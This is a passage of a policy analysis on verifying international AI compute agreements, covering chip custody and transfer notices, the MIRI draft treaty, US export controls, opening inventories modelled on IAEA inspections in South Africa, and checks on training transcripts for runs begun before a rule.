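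If Malaysia gets no advance notice of a shipment, a smuggler who diverts all of it only has to destroy the papers, and nobody there will know it was due. The American authority would eventually notice that no confirmation had arrived, but by then the chips could be anywhere.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, has published a draft treaty with detailed rules of this type. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the treaty as a way to stop the development of AI that far exceeds humans at every cognitive task. Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s at a declared site. Governments would give at least 14 days' notice of every planned transfer, domestic or international, and a central technical body would have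 to approve it. The sending and receiving countries would agree on the route, custody and receipt, and inspectors could watch the transfer. A broken chip would count as a working one until the body had arranged for someone to certify its destruction, so a country could not account for missing chips just by claiming that they had burned in a warehouse fire.

Models do not fit this procedure, because the receiving country can confirm that a copy of the weights arrived but not that no other copy went elsewhere. It therefore makes more sense for countries to notify one another of training runs. One country would tell another when a run will start, at which site, on how many chips and with how much total computation expected, and would later report how it ended. Since the receiving country has no shipment to compare with this notice, it has to look for inconsistencies with other evidence, such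 as the site's power use or the ledger of GPU-hours.

### Whose word to accept

Mutual recognition takes the least work. One country judges another's system adequate and then accepts its certificates without repeating the checks. The Kimberley Process relies on this arrangement. But a certificate from a careless authority is accepted as readily as one from a careful authority, so smugglers have a strong incentive to seek out the careless one.

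Recent American policy towards the United Arab Emirates resembles one-sided recognition. In July 2026 the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), approved the Emirati government and certain companies to receive advanced chips without licences. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) cites the two countries' military partnership, the Emirates' commitment to prevent diversion and its promised investments in the United States, but mentions no inspections. Four months later BIS introduced a licence requirement for other advanced-chip exports to the country, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved parties, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Recognising named companies is safer than recognising a whole country, but the decision still rests on an alliance, and the United States and China have no comparable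 basis for trusting each other.

An international body could issue or check the certificates itself. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. According to figures that Scher and colleagues quote, it uses over 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals. The treaty they propose would create a Coalition Technical Body to track chips, check how owners use them and adjust the thresholds. An Executive Council, initially consisting of the United States and China, would sit above this body and appoint its director-general. Either country could veto the body's decisions.

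The council would give a veto to each of the two countries with the most to hide, whereas the Kimberley Process gives one to each of 60 participants. The draft requires consensus for the council's proactive decisions and also has the council approve challenge inspections, which one country demands because it suspects another. Together, these provisions would let a suspected country block an inspection of itself. The draft cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as its model for challenge inspections, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote against it, a default that a council of two needs even more.

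Any such body also needs a way to include Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but which few governments recognise as a state. Scher and colleagues propose copying Taiwan's arrangement with the IAEA, which inspects Taiwanese nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with the United States even though Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. The diamond scheme also includes Taiwan without treating it as a state. Its counts for 2024 include seven export certificates from "Chinese Taipei", which a footnote describes as a trading entity that meets the minimum requirements.

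Rival states can also check each other directly, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under their missile treaties. The MIRI draft applies this approach to training. It would ban new runs above 10^24 FLOP and require a report to the technical body before any run above 10^22. The report must include all the training code and data, and an estimate of total FLOP. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China must then approve the run in writing. They check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and either side can refuse approval or demand changes. During the run, the technical body can request checkpoints and order a pause.

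This would produce much better evidence than any notification duty now in force, because both rivals would see the code and data before training began. It would also be slow. Meta's Llama cluster could perform 10^22 FLOP in about 26 minutes, so a large laboratory might need two governments' signatures for many routine experiments. The draft sets no deadline for an inspector's answer, so each country could delay the other's companies. Scher and colleagues might accept the delay, since they aim to halt the field's advance, but a treaty meant only to enforce a ceiling would need a higher reporting threshold or a time limit.

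Existing thresholds for what counts as "large" also differ widely. Any new model that crosses the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold would use at least ten times the training compute that the draft's ban allows.

### What a state can disclose

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a trade-off between transparency and security, since what a country reveals to show that it is complying can also make it less secure. This applies to chip locations as well as model weights, because a full register that helps inspectors could also help an air force choose targets. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and count it as an advantage that concentrated chips are easier to disable if a country breaks the agreement, though the country disclosing the locations may disagree.

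Arms control offers some compromises. Under the START I treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic weapons in a classified annex. Under the earlier treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors outside a former missile factory could weigh large vehicles as they left, and x-ray some of them, but could not enter the factory. The MIRI draft lets inspectors read a developer's code and data on site but forbids them to take away any storage device. That protects a terabyte of training data fairly well, but does little to protect an idea about the learning algorithm, because an inspector can remember it.

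Cryptography allows finer distinctions. The table gives one possible division, built from commitments, ledgers and reruns.

| What the foreign verifier wants to know | What it receives | What it does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Which chips are there? | Their number, a Merkle root of the register, and the entries it picks for inspection | The other entries |
| Is this the model from the declared run? | A hash of the weights | The weights |
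| Did the run stay under the limit? | Yes or no, and the counting rule | The exact total, the model's size and the number of tokens |
| Did the declared code and data produce the model? | Pass or fail | Code, data and checkpoints |
| Did the chips do anything else? | Unexplained GPU-hours, as a share of capacity | Customers and their jobs |

The answers have to be computed somewhere both sides trust, because neither will accept them from the other's computers. Harack and colleagues propose putting simple verification devices in ordinary data centres and building a separate centre that both countries have verified. The two sides could check the centre's equipment by sampling, as Baker and colleagues suggest for chips, and inspect the test program together. The developer would send its encrypted records to the centre, the program would check them against the commitments, and only the result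 would leave the building.

Even one-word answers can leak secrets if the verifier chooses the questions freely. With 20 yes-or-no questions, each halving the remaining range, it could pin down a secret number to one part in a million. The two countries therefore have to agree on the questions beforehand and limit how often either can ask them.

Harack and colleagues judge that states could not yet verify rules about computation in data centres, but could do so after about five years of serious effort. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, for instance that developers will be able to split training among many small sites with little loss of efficiency, and that states will want to verify even secret military uses. They think states could already verify agreements to pool resources for a shared project, because the members of a joint institution can see what it does. A notification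 system lacks this advantage because it has to show that nothing else happened on hardware the other side controls.

### What the law requires today

The EU's duty comes closest to a notification of a training run. Under the AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model passing 10^25 FLOP, or of knowing that it will. Developers plan large runs in advance, so the second condition can require notice before the run begins. If the operator of the Llama cluster had realized that its model would cross the threshold only when it did so, on day 18, it would have had until day 32 to notify the Commission.

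The notice must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. The provider may argue that its model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk. It must also keep technical documentation that includes the training time and the amount of computation. The Commission publishes a list of the models it classifies as posing systemic risk, and it can evaluate a model itself or through independent experts.

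The notice lacks most parts of a provenance certificate. It does not have to identify the chips, no hardware signs it, and the Commission's guidelines allow a 30% margin in the estimate. It also goes to only one authority. An American company that sells its model in Europe notifies the Commission, but the American government does not countersign the notice. The duty generally does not cover a model that its developer uses only at home and never offers in the EU, however large the run.

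American law deals mainly with chips. From 15 January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for exports to China of the Nvidia H200 and comparable or weaker chips. The rule measures speed in "total processing performance" (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, that is 990 × 16, or 15,840. Case-by-case review applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below a set limit.

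To qualify, the exporter must certify that the sale meets several conditions. It must not delay orders from American customers. The total performance shipped to China and Macau together may not exceed half the total performance of the same product shipped to customers in the United States. The buyer must not be a military user and must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list any remote users from China, Russia and six other places. A buyer that rents out computing may not pass on models trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the application, unless BIS agrees.

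A laboratory independent of the exporter then has to test every shipment, though it may test only a representative sample. It confirms that the chips' speed, memory and connections do not exceed what the application describes. The tests must take place in the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the country on their way to China.

BIS thus has good evidence of what kind of chip leaves the country, but much weaker evidence of what happens to it afterwards. The conditions don't require a register of individual chips or confirmation of receipt from a Chinese authority. Only the promise about trained models concerns a model's history, and it relies on the buyer's word. BIS says it will routinely check the certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate, but its options inside China are limited.

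A later rule, which took effect when BIS published it on 19 November 2026, targets companies that rent in a third country the chips they could not import. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country on an American restricted list. That is equivalent to about 758 H100s, which would take nearly 13 months to perform 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. Connected data centres that share work count as one, so dividing the chips among them does not avoid the limit.

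The duty can also arise after delivery. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre's operator needs permission if the centre starts to provide restricted access on chips it already has. A chip's legal status can therefore change with its use, and the evidence for such changes is what the data centre knows about its customers. Exporters must obtain details of the customer checks, including who owns or controls each customer. If a data centre refuses to provide them, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of the forbidden use. According to Holland & Knight, the rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains a model for a Chinese company, if the exporter has reason to know.

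That presumption gives exporters a strong incentive to ask questions. But the answers are about companies, and a company can look respectable while it trains a model for someone else. A workload certificate would at least tie the rented chips to a particular model. The rule does not require one or limit the FLOP in a run.

The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside its export regulations, and that it supported a bill in Congress to extend its authority. A foreign data centre could argue that Congress never gave BIS the authority to make the rule.

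One of the rule's lesser provisions looks more like the diamond scheme. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, but those to recipients with an American parent are exempt if someone files a monthly report. According to National Law Review, the report lists the parties and their parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. The list does not include serial numbers. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that the country plans to make data centres disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

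If both governments collect and exchange these figures, they could compare what American exporters say they sent with what Malaysian data centres say they received. That would be the first half of a Kimberley procedure. But from quantities alone they could tell that 500 chips were missing, not which ones, and a smuggler could hide the loss by substituting 500 others.

On 16 October 2026 China published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology that is already public, for instance through an open-source release, would also be exempt. A Chinese licence could therefore show that the government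 had allowed a technology to leave the country, but it would give little information about how a developer trained a model or on which chips. Because of the exemptions, many of the Chinese models that foreigners use would not need a licence.

### Who may act as a checker

The January chip rule sets unusually specific conditions for outside testing laboratories. A laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no controlling owner from China or another restricted country. It may not hold a financial stake in the exporter, the buyer or any other party to the sale, and may earn nothing from the export except its testing fee. It must also have the technical skill to measure the chips. BIS can withdraw a laboratory's approval at any time and for any reason.

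These conditions address a laboratory's ownership better than its dependence on the exporter. The exporter chooses and pays the laboratory, so one that fails too many shipments may lose customers. The threat of losing approval gives the laboratory a reason to be strict, provided that BIS retests some of the chips. If an authority chose the laboratory and charged the exporter, much of the problem would go away.

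AB 1405, a California bill introduced in 2025, would create a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report their misconduct. A register makes auditors easier to find and hold responsible, but it doesn't prove they are competent. SB 813, another California bill from that year, would, as introduced, let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and would give developers of certified models a defence in some lawsuits over injury or damage. That defence would give developers a reason to seek certification, but also a reason to choose the most lenient certifier, as diamond smugglers look for the most careless certificate office. The attorney general would therefore have to compare the certifiers' work and remove the bad ones.

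An auditor of training runs needs different skills from an auditor of safety policies. It has to rerun segments of training, check hardware signatures and reconcile a ledger of GPU-hours, and it needs access to a cluster to do this. Finding an auditor whose nationality is acceptable to rival governments is harder. Requiring American headquarters makes sense for American export control, but neither China nor the United States would accept an auditor based in the other country. They would have to accredit one jointly or, as in the MIRI draft, each send their own.

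## How can chips made before the rule be brought into the record?

Chips already in service when a rule takes effect have no signed factory entry to start their custody record, so their owners must declare them in an opening inventory. Every later check depends on that inventory because inspectors draw their samples from registered chips. A chip left out at the start can stay hidden even if officials carefully record every later sale, repair and destruction.

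No opening inventory will be perfect. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) therefore sets the more modest aim of verifying that there are not "many" cutting-edge chips at undeclared locations. The threshold for "many" depends on how much computation the rule allows.

### The existing stock

Nobody has a list of the world's AI chips, and the most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI. Its article *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that the stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. It estimates that companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of that year, and that roughly 16 million of these were running, since new chips take time to install. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year, a rate that would bring the total to about 52 million H100 equivalents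 by the end of 2026. The number of physical chips is smaller. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, put it at about 20 million in August 2026, also citing Epoch AI.

Most of this hardware would be easy to declare. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the computing power at the end of 2025, so these five companies could supply most of the inventory from their own asset registers. The other 29% was equivalent to nearly six million H100s.

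These estimates are too rough to reveal hidden chips. Most of the 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two, and the figures do not subtract chips that owners have retired. For Nvidia, Epoch AI divides the company's revenue by estimated prices. In a rare test of this method, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the calculation gave 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs shipped outside China by October 2025, while Nvidia's chief executive said the number was 3 million. The difference of 460,000 chips is small for a study of the industry, but too large for finding hidden chips.

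Counting one country's chips from outside is harder still. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, reports two estimates. One analyst added up shipments, smuggling, domestic production and rented foreign computing, and estimated that China had about 2.7 million H100 equivalents. A colleague who had not seen this figure estimated how much computation China's AI services need and reached 2.8 million. This agreement does not settle the total, because the second estimate assumes that 20% of China's chips are working at any moment. The colleague treats anything from 10% to 30% as plausible, which gives totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million.

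### Searching for undeclared chips

In an appendix to their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues describe eleven ways to find existing chips. Some help a government find undeclared chips held by companies or individuals in its own country. Others help foreign governments check that that government is not hiding any itself, which is harder.

The process starts with mandatory reporting of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. This will find the chips of owners who know about the law and obey it. Scher and colleagues also rate reporting as very useful for international verification. That rating seems too high, because a government with a secret data centre will leave it out of its report.

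Sales records are better evidence than owners' declarations because the owner does not write them. Chip makers, server builders such as Dell and Supermicro, and distributors would hand over several years of records, and officials would compare the buyers with the owners who had declared chips. Scher and colleagues argue that even a classified government project probably bought its chips through a traceable channel at some point.

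Records may not trace chips beyond the first buyer, though. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at its sites, according to press reports quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The gap of about 50,000 is a good reason to investigate, but it does not prove smuggling, and Epoch AI says it is possible that none of those GPUs reached China. Customs records can be just as hard to reconcile. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

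Satellites and electricity data can reveal large sites regardless of the paperwork. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and cooling and other equipment roughly double that. The table's power figures are calculated from this total. Its training times and deadlines come from the draft treaty, which would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP.

| Cluster size (H100 equivalents) | Approximate power use | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for registering clusters of this size |
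|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 140 kilowatts | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 2 years | Year 2 |

A site that uses 140 megawatts needs transmission lines visible from space. Its owner could disguise it as another heavy user of electricity, such as an aluminium smelter, so Scher and colleagues would send inspectors to every smelter. A 140-kilowatt cluster could go unnoticed in an ordinary office building or factory. The registration deadlines for smaller clusters roughly match the time those clusters would need to complete a banned run. But a cluster just below 10,000 H100s could complete one in little more than a day and would not have to be on the register until day 10.

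An inspection can show what is inside a suspicious building, because racks and cooling equipment are hard to mistake for anything else. The draft requires the host country to admit inspectors within 24 hours of an approved demand, and officials may search people and vehicles leaving in the meantime. It limits inspections to 20 per country each year, which may be enough to follow up good leads but not to search for clusters of 100 chips.

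Small owners may respond better to money. A government could buy their chips or offer cheap electricity to owners who keep their chips in a monitored building. It could also buy broken chips so that nobody repairs them in secret. Police could pose as buyers or sellers on the black market. Foreign governments could not easily run these undercover operations without violating the country's sovereignty.

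For secret state projects, Scher and colleagues rely heavily on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. A data centre needs builders, cooling technicians, suppliers and researchers, any of whom might talk. The draft would cancel confidentiality agreements that forbid these people to report violations, and would offer them and their families asylum. A detailed tip could reveal a site that every other method had missed, but a lack of tips is much weaker evidence that no site exists, especially where informants have reason to fear prison.

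### What a balance can show

Once the declarations are in, a verifier can compare them with production:

unexplained remainder = chips produced − chips declared − documented losses

The following worldwide figures are invented.

| Entry | Chips |
|---|---:|
| Produced before the rule | 12,000,000 |
| Declared in the opening inventory | 11,200,000 |
| Documented losses, such as scrapped or burned chips | 500,000 |
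| **Unexplained remainder** | **300,000** |

If the production figure is an outside estimate that could be wrong by 10% either way, the true remainder could be anywhere from −900,000 to 1,500,000. The negative values reflect error in the estimate, since owners cannot have held or scrapped more chips than were made. With a range this wide, the verifier cannot tell whether any chips are missing. If the makers share their production records and the possible error falls to 0.5%, the range narrows to between 240,000 and 360,000, and some chips are certainly unaccounted for.

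The 300,000 missing chips may not be hidden, because before the rule owners had little reason to keep proof that they had thrown a chip away. If owners scrapped 2% of all chips without paperwork, that would explain 240,000 of the missing chips. With serial numbers, the verifier could ask each missing chip's first buyer what happened to it.

Even if the remainder were zero, up to 60,000 chips could be hidden, because the production figure could be off by that many. Running at 40% utilisation, 60,000 H100s could pass the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in five days. The balance can therefore reveal a large hidden stock, but other methods are needed to rule out a smaller one that could still break the rule.

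This problem shrinks somewhat over time. Epoch AI thinks AI chips typically last between three and six years. If total capacity kept growing 2.6 times a year and factories registered every new chip, chips made before the rule would make up at most 15% of capacity after two years. An agreement that stopped the growth, as the draft treaty might, would lose much of this benefit. Even a small share of the world's capacity, if hidden, could also be enough to complete a banned run.

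### South Africa's first declaration

Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem in South Africa, which joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and gave the IAEA its first declaration of nuclear material that October. Inspectors had to check that the declared material existed, and the agency's member states also asked them to establish that the list was complete. After its experiences in Iraq and North Korea, the agency had concluded that "correctness is not good enough", as IAEA inspector Demetrius Perricos explained in an interview published by PNNL, an American national laboratory.

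The team's main tool was a balance. Natural uranium contains a small proportion of uranium-235, the form used in bombs, and an enrichment plant concentrates it in one part of the uranium while depleting the rest. The plant does not create or destroy any uranium-235, so

uranium-235 put in = uranium-235 in the enriched part + uranium-235 in the depleted part + losses

If someone had secretly removed enriched uranium, the two sides of the balance would not match. IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes how the team calculated balances for two enrichment plants and found an apparent discrepancy in both. The likely cause was poor bookkeeping. The pilot plant, which had made the highly enriched uranium, had no formal programme for measuring its depleted uranium because its managers saw little financial value in it.

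The inspectors therefore compared South Africa's production claims with logs of which equipment had been running and, from 1980 on, with the pilot plant's electricity use. The rules required South Africa to keep records for only five years, but many went back to the mid-1970s. The records agreed with one another and with the declared output. South Africa withheld the shipping papers for some imported uranium to protect its suppliers. In September 1992 the inspectors reported that they had "found no evidence" that the inventory was incomplete.

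On 24 March 1993 South Africa's president announced that the country had built nuclear weapons and then given them up. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reports that it had completed six devices and part of a seventh. Workers had melted down the devices' uranium and returned it to the civilian Atomic Energy Corporation by 6 September 1991, ten days before the inspection agreement took effect. South Africa's declaration under that agreement had already included the bomb material, as ingots. In 1992 inspectors visited a desert site and correctly reported finding no evidence of nuclear testing, but the site had two shafts that South Africa had dug for a nuclear test and never used.

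The announcement gave the inspectors a second set of records to check the inventory against, but did not show that the inventory was wrong. They visited the weapons factory and its vaults, interviewed staff, and traced the highly enriched uranium from the energy corporation to the weapons programme and back. The team had also continued to investigate the pilot plant's discrepancy, and had explained much of it by examining technical reports on chemical losses peculiar to the plant and thousands of operating records. In September 1993 the IAEA went further than "no evidence" and found it "reasonable to conclude" that the declared amount of highly enriched uranium matched what the plant could have produced.

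Some of the history could not be recovered. The government had finished destroying most of the secret weapons documents the day before the announcement. Nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into the weapons programme, and the discrepancy at the other enrichment plant had still not been explained.

### How far the comparison goes

Old business records can be excellent evidence, as they were in South Africa, because people wrote them before anyone planned to show them to an inspector. Electricity bills, invoices and repair logs could provide similar evidence for chips. A rule should therefore require owners to preserve such records from the day governments announce it, well before the inventory is due. It should also let owners correct honest mistakes. The IAEA expected errors in South Africa's declaration, which did need a number of corrections.

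Chips are in some ways easier to count than uranium. They come in whole units with serial numbers, and a missing chip can be traced to its first buyer. Most countries do not make their own AI chips, so a government that wants to hide some cannot easily alter the production records, which are in Taiwan or with an American company. This advantage does not apply to Huawei's chips in China, because an American verifier would depend on Chinese-held production records. Even Epoch AI relies on outside analysts' estimates for Huawei.

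The inspectors in South Africa also had a simpler search than chip inspectors would. The country had made its highly enriched uranium at one plant, whose capacity limited how much could exist, and its government wanted to be believed. AI chips are spread among many owners, and a rival state might cooperate only as far as it had to.

The largest difference is that an accurate inventory of chips limits what a country can train from then on but does not show what it has already trained. When workers melted down South Africa's bombs, the weapons were destroyed and the uranium went into the inventory. A data centre can declare all its chips on the first day of a rule and still hold the weights of a model trained on them the week before.

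### A first certificate for an old chip

An inspector who registers an old chip sees it only on that day, so the first certificate should separate what the inspector saw from what the papers show about earlier years. Suppose an inspector finds an H100 in a data centre in Johor on 3 March 2027. The manufacturer's records show that it went to a distributor in June 2025, and the present owner has an invoice from February 2026. The certificate can include those facts and a note that nobody has accounted for the eight months in between.

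| Earlier history | Available evidence | What the certificate can state |
|---|---|---|
| Documented | The maker's, sellers' and owner's records agree and leave no gap | Seen here on this date, with records for every earlier period |
| Partly documented | Some records are missing or conflict | Seen here on this date, with a list of the periods covered and the gaps |
| Unknown | No reliable papers | Seen here on this date |

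For an older chip, "documented" still means less than it would for a new one, because no inspector watched the earlier transfers. The certificate should record where each document came from. An invoice that also appears in the seller's old accounts is much better evidence than one the owner produced after the rule took effect.

Later certificates must keep any gaps in a chip's recorded history. Otherwise a smuggler could register a stolen chip with an unknown history, sell it abroad and let the buyer's government issue a clean certificate. Diamond traders lose the country of origin in a similar way when they mix parcels. But a gap should not count as proof of wrongdoing, since many honest buyers of second-hand equipment will have one. If owners expect a penalty for every gap, some will keep their chips off the register, which is the main argument for an amnesty.

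### Adding identity and location by firmware

Registration can also give old chips some of the features a rule would require of new ones. If a chip already has a private key, the inspector can enter the matching public key in the register, so that the chip can identify itself remotely from then on. A chip without a usable key needs a physical fingerprint or a tamper-evident seal. A fingerprint taken at registration cannot show that this is the chip the factory shipped under that serial number, because nobody fingerprinted the chip at the factory.

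New firmware could also let old chips respond to location checks, but owners decide whether to install it. Scher and colleagues suggest bundling this firmware with security and performance updates, so that owners who refuse tracking also miss those updates. That would put pressure on a company whose chips are connected to the internet and serve customers, but it would matter little to a government running a secret cluster on an isolated network.

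The updates could still help with the search. If the manufacturer knows which chips have the new firmware, it can use its sales records to give inspectors a list of the chips without it. Many of these will be broken, in storage or on private networks for good reasons. Inspectors can cross off the chips they have already seen and question the first buyers of the rest, starting with those who bought thousands.

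## Can a certificate prove anything about a run begun before the rule?

An inspector can still test an old chip, but a run that began before the cut-off date survives only as weights, files, bills and people's memories. A certificate issued now can prove some things about such a run, for example that the developer's known chips were too few for it to have passed a threshold. It cannot prove that the developer has declared all the training behind the model. What else it can prove depends largely on which records the developer kept and whether the run had finished by the cut-off date.

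| Run on the cut-off date | What a verifier can show | What evidence can make more likely | What is out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished, full transcript | The code, data and checkpoints fit together, and account for at least a certain amount of training | The run began from random weights, on the declared date | That no other training contributed to the model |
| Finished, partial records | The known chips could not have exceeded a certain total | The approximate total, and some of the data | The complete data, their order and the exact total |
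| Still in progress | The code, data and computation of the part after the cut-off date | The history of the starting checkpoint, as far as old records support it | That the declared history is the checkpoint's only one |

### When the full transcript survives

Choi and colleagues set two conditions for a training transcript. It must be faithful, meaning that training on the declared data leads from each checkpoint to the next. It must also be unique, meaning that the developer could not have found a different dataset and history ending in the same weights. A verifier can test faithfulness years later by rerunning segments and measuring memorisation. Uniqueness depends on the data-derived seed, which the developer must use from the first training step. Few earlier runs will have one, because no rule required it.

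Without that seed, the developer could falsely declare that the run started from the finished weights, which leaves no training to explain. A verifier would reject this, since initial weights should look random. But tests for randomness are loose enough that a forger can choose starting weights that pass and are still close to the finished ones. A forger can also invent or reorder data so that each update moves the weights in the desired direction.

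For a compute threshold, the more worrying forgery is gluing, in which a developer reports the early checkpoints of one run, then the late checkpoints of another, and omits the second run's earlier training. Choi and colleagues simulated this with their small GPT-2 models, switching runs after the ninth checkpoint. The weights jumped at the join, and the model showed no sign of having memorised the data it had supposedly just been trained on. In a separate experiment, the researchers hid such a jump by inventing checkpoints that moved gradually from one set of weights to the other, but these failed the memorisation test.

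The known forgeries leave traces, at least in a model with 124 million weights. A transcript that passes all these tests is good evidence that the developer did at least the declared training, but weaker evidence that nothing else happened. Choi and colleagues expect that a forger might combine attacks to defeat the separate defences, or hide a jump by misreporting the learning rate.

Outsiders have already tested finished runs this way. The research group EleutherAI published the exact order of the training data for its Pythia models, which let Choi and colleagues run the memorisation test on them.

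A verifier may also be able to identify a run's starting weights after the fact. Training software usually generates them from a short seed. A 32-bit seed allows about 4.3 billion starting points, far too few for a forger to find one close to a trained model with billions of weights. If the first checkpoint matches what standard software produces from such a seed, the developer almost certainly did not tailor it. Will Depue discovered that traces of the initial random numbers can survive in a finished model, so a verifier might also be able to link the finished weights to a particular start. A verifier could not use either method to measure how much training happened in between.

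### When checkpoints or data are missing

A developer that never expected an inspection may have deleted most of its checkpoints to save storage. If two neighbouring checkpoints and the training data used between them survive, a verifier can still rerun that segment, but a long segment takes a lot of compute. If Meta had kept only 100 evenly spaced checkpoints from the Llama 3.1 405B run, each segment would take 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP. A verifier with 1,024 H100s at 40% utilisation would need 11 days to repeat one.

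Choi and colleagues suggest a less demanding procedure for such cases. The verifier picks a segment, and the developer repeats it on its own cluster, saving checkpoints much more often. The verifier then tests the shorter segments, and can ask the developer to divide them again if they are still too long. Meta's original cluster could repeat one of the 100 segments in about 16 hours. If it saved 100 checkpoints along the way, the verifier could rerun one of the shorter segments in under three hours. The repeated segment also has to end close to the original checkpoint, or the developer has only shown that it can train some other model.

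Missing data are harder to replace. If the developer has lost part of the dataset, nobody can rerun the segments that used it. A verifier can get some evidence about the missing data by testing whether the finished model has memorised particular texts, but memorisation fades, so the test works best for data from late in the run. The verifier also cannot tell from the weights how many tokens the developer trained on, and needs other evidence to calculate the total FLOP.

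### Which evidence deserves the most weight

The strength of an old record as evidence depends mainly on who could have shaped it to suit today's claim. Commitments published during the run are the strongest evidence, followed by records that other companies kept, then checkpoints that pass a rerun, and last the developer's own statement.

Suppose a developer publishes the hash of its training log in May 2026 and opens the log for an inspector in 2028. A matching hash proves that the log existed in May 2026, but the log may already have been false or may leave out a second cluster. The developer could also have written five different logs, published five hashes and opened only the most convenient log. To prevent this, each developer needs a single public list of numbered commitments, and the verifier needs the right to open any of them. An early commitment is valuable because the developer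 fixed its account before it knew which threshold or date would matter.

Releasing a model's weights has the same effect. Thousands of people have copies of Llama 3.1 405B from 2024, so Meta could not now pretend to have finished the model later.

A hash gives only the latest date on which something could have been created. It can show that a checkpoint predates the rule, but not that the checkpoint was new when the developer hashed it. For a future run, the developer can also prove an earliest date by mixing into the seed a public random number that nobody could have known before that day. For an old run, dates in the training text are a partial substitute. A model trained on news from June was still in training in June or later, though the run may have begun long before.

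Start dates are hard to verify even for publicized runs. Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it had moved the start of its next pre-training run from November to January. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the day the run begins. A hash of the November schedule, published in October, would have shown that the schedule existed, but not that the company meant to follow it.

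Other companies' records are harder for a developer to tailor. A cloud provider that billed a developer for 21.6 million GPU-hours in 2025 did so to get paid, and the developer had good reason to dispute an overcharge. The developer would have needed the provider's help at the time to understate that figure in anticipation of a later rule. Shipping papers can show when the chips arrived, and an electricity supplier's readings can show when they were busy. None of these records identifies the model the chips were training. Companies that train in their own data centres, such as Google, also have no outside cloud bill to offer.

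Rerun checkpoints rank third even though they contain the most detail. They are the only evidence of the four that can show which computation took place, but the developer supplies all the files and decides which runs to include, so a verifier also needs outside records. A bill for 21.6 million GPU-hours and a transcript that accounts for 20 million of them are much more convincing together than either would be alone.

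The developer's own statement ranks last as evidence, but some statements are better than others. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. As techtrenches.dev notes, a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so a prospectus is better evidence than a blog post. Individual employees can be better witnesses than the company, since an engineer may remember a discarded run that appears in no log. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends interviews and whistleblower programmes because they can test many kinds of claim, including those about how a company develops its models.

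An outside assessor can inspect records that a company will not publish, but readers may have to take the assessor's word. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the research organisation METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A certificate based on such an assessment would be useful mainly to governments that trust METR.

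### Lower and upper bounds

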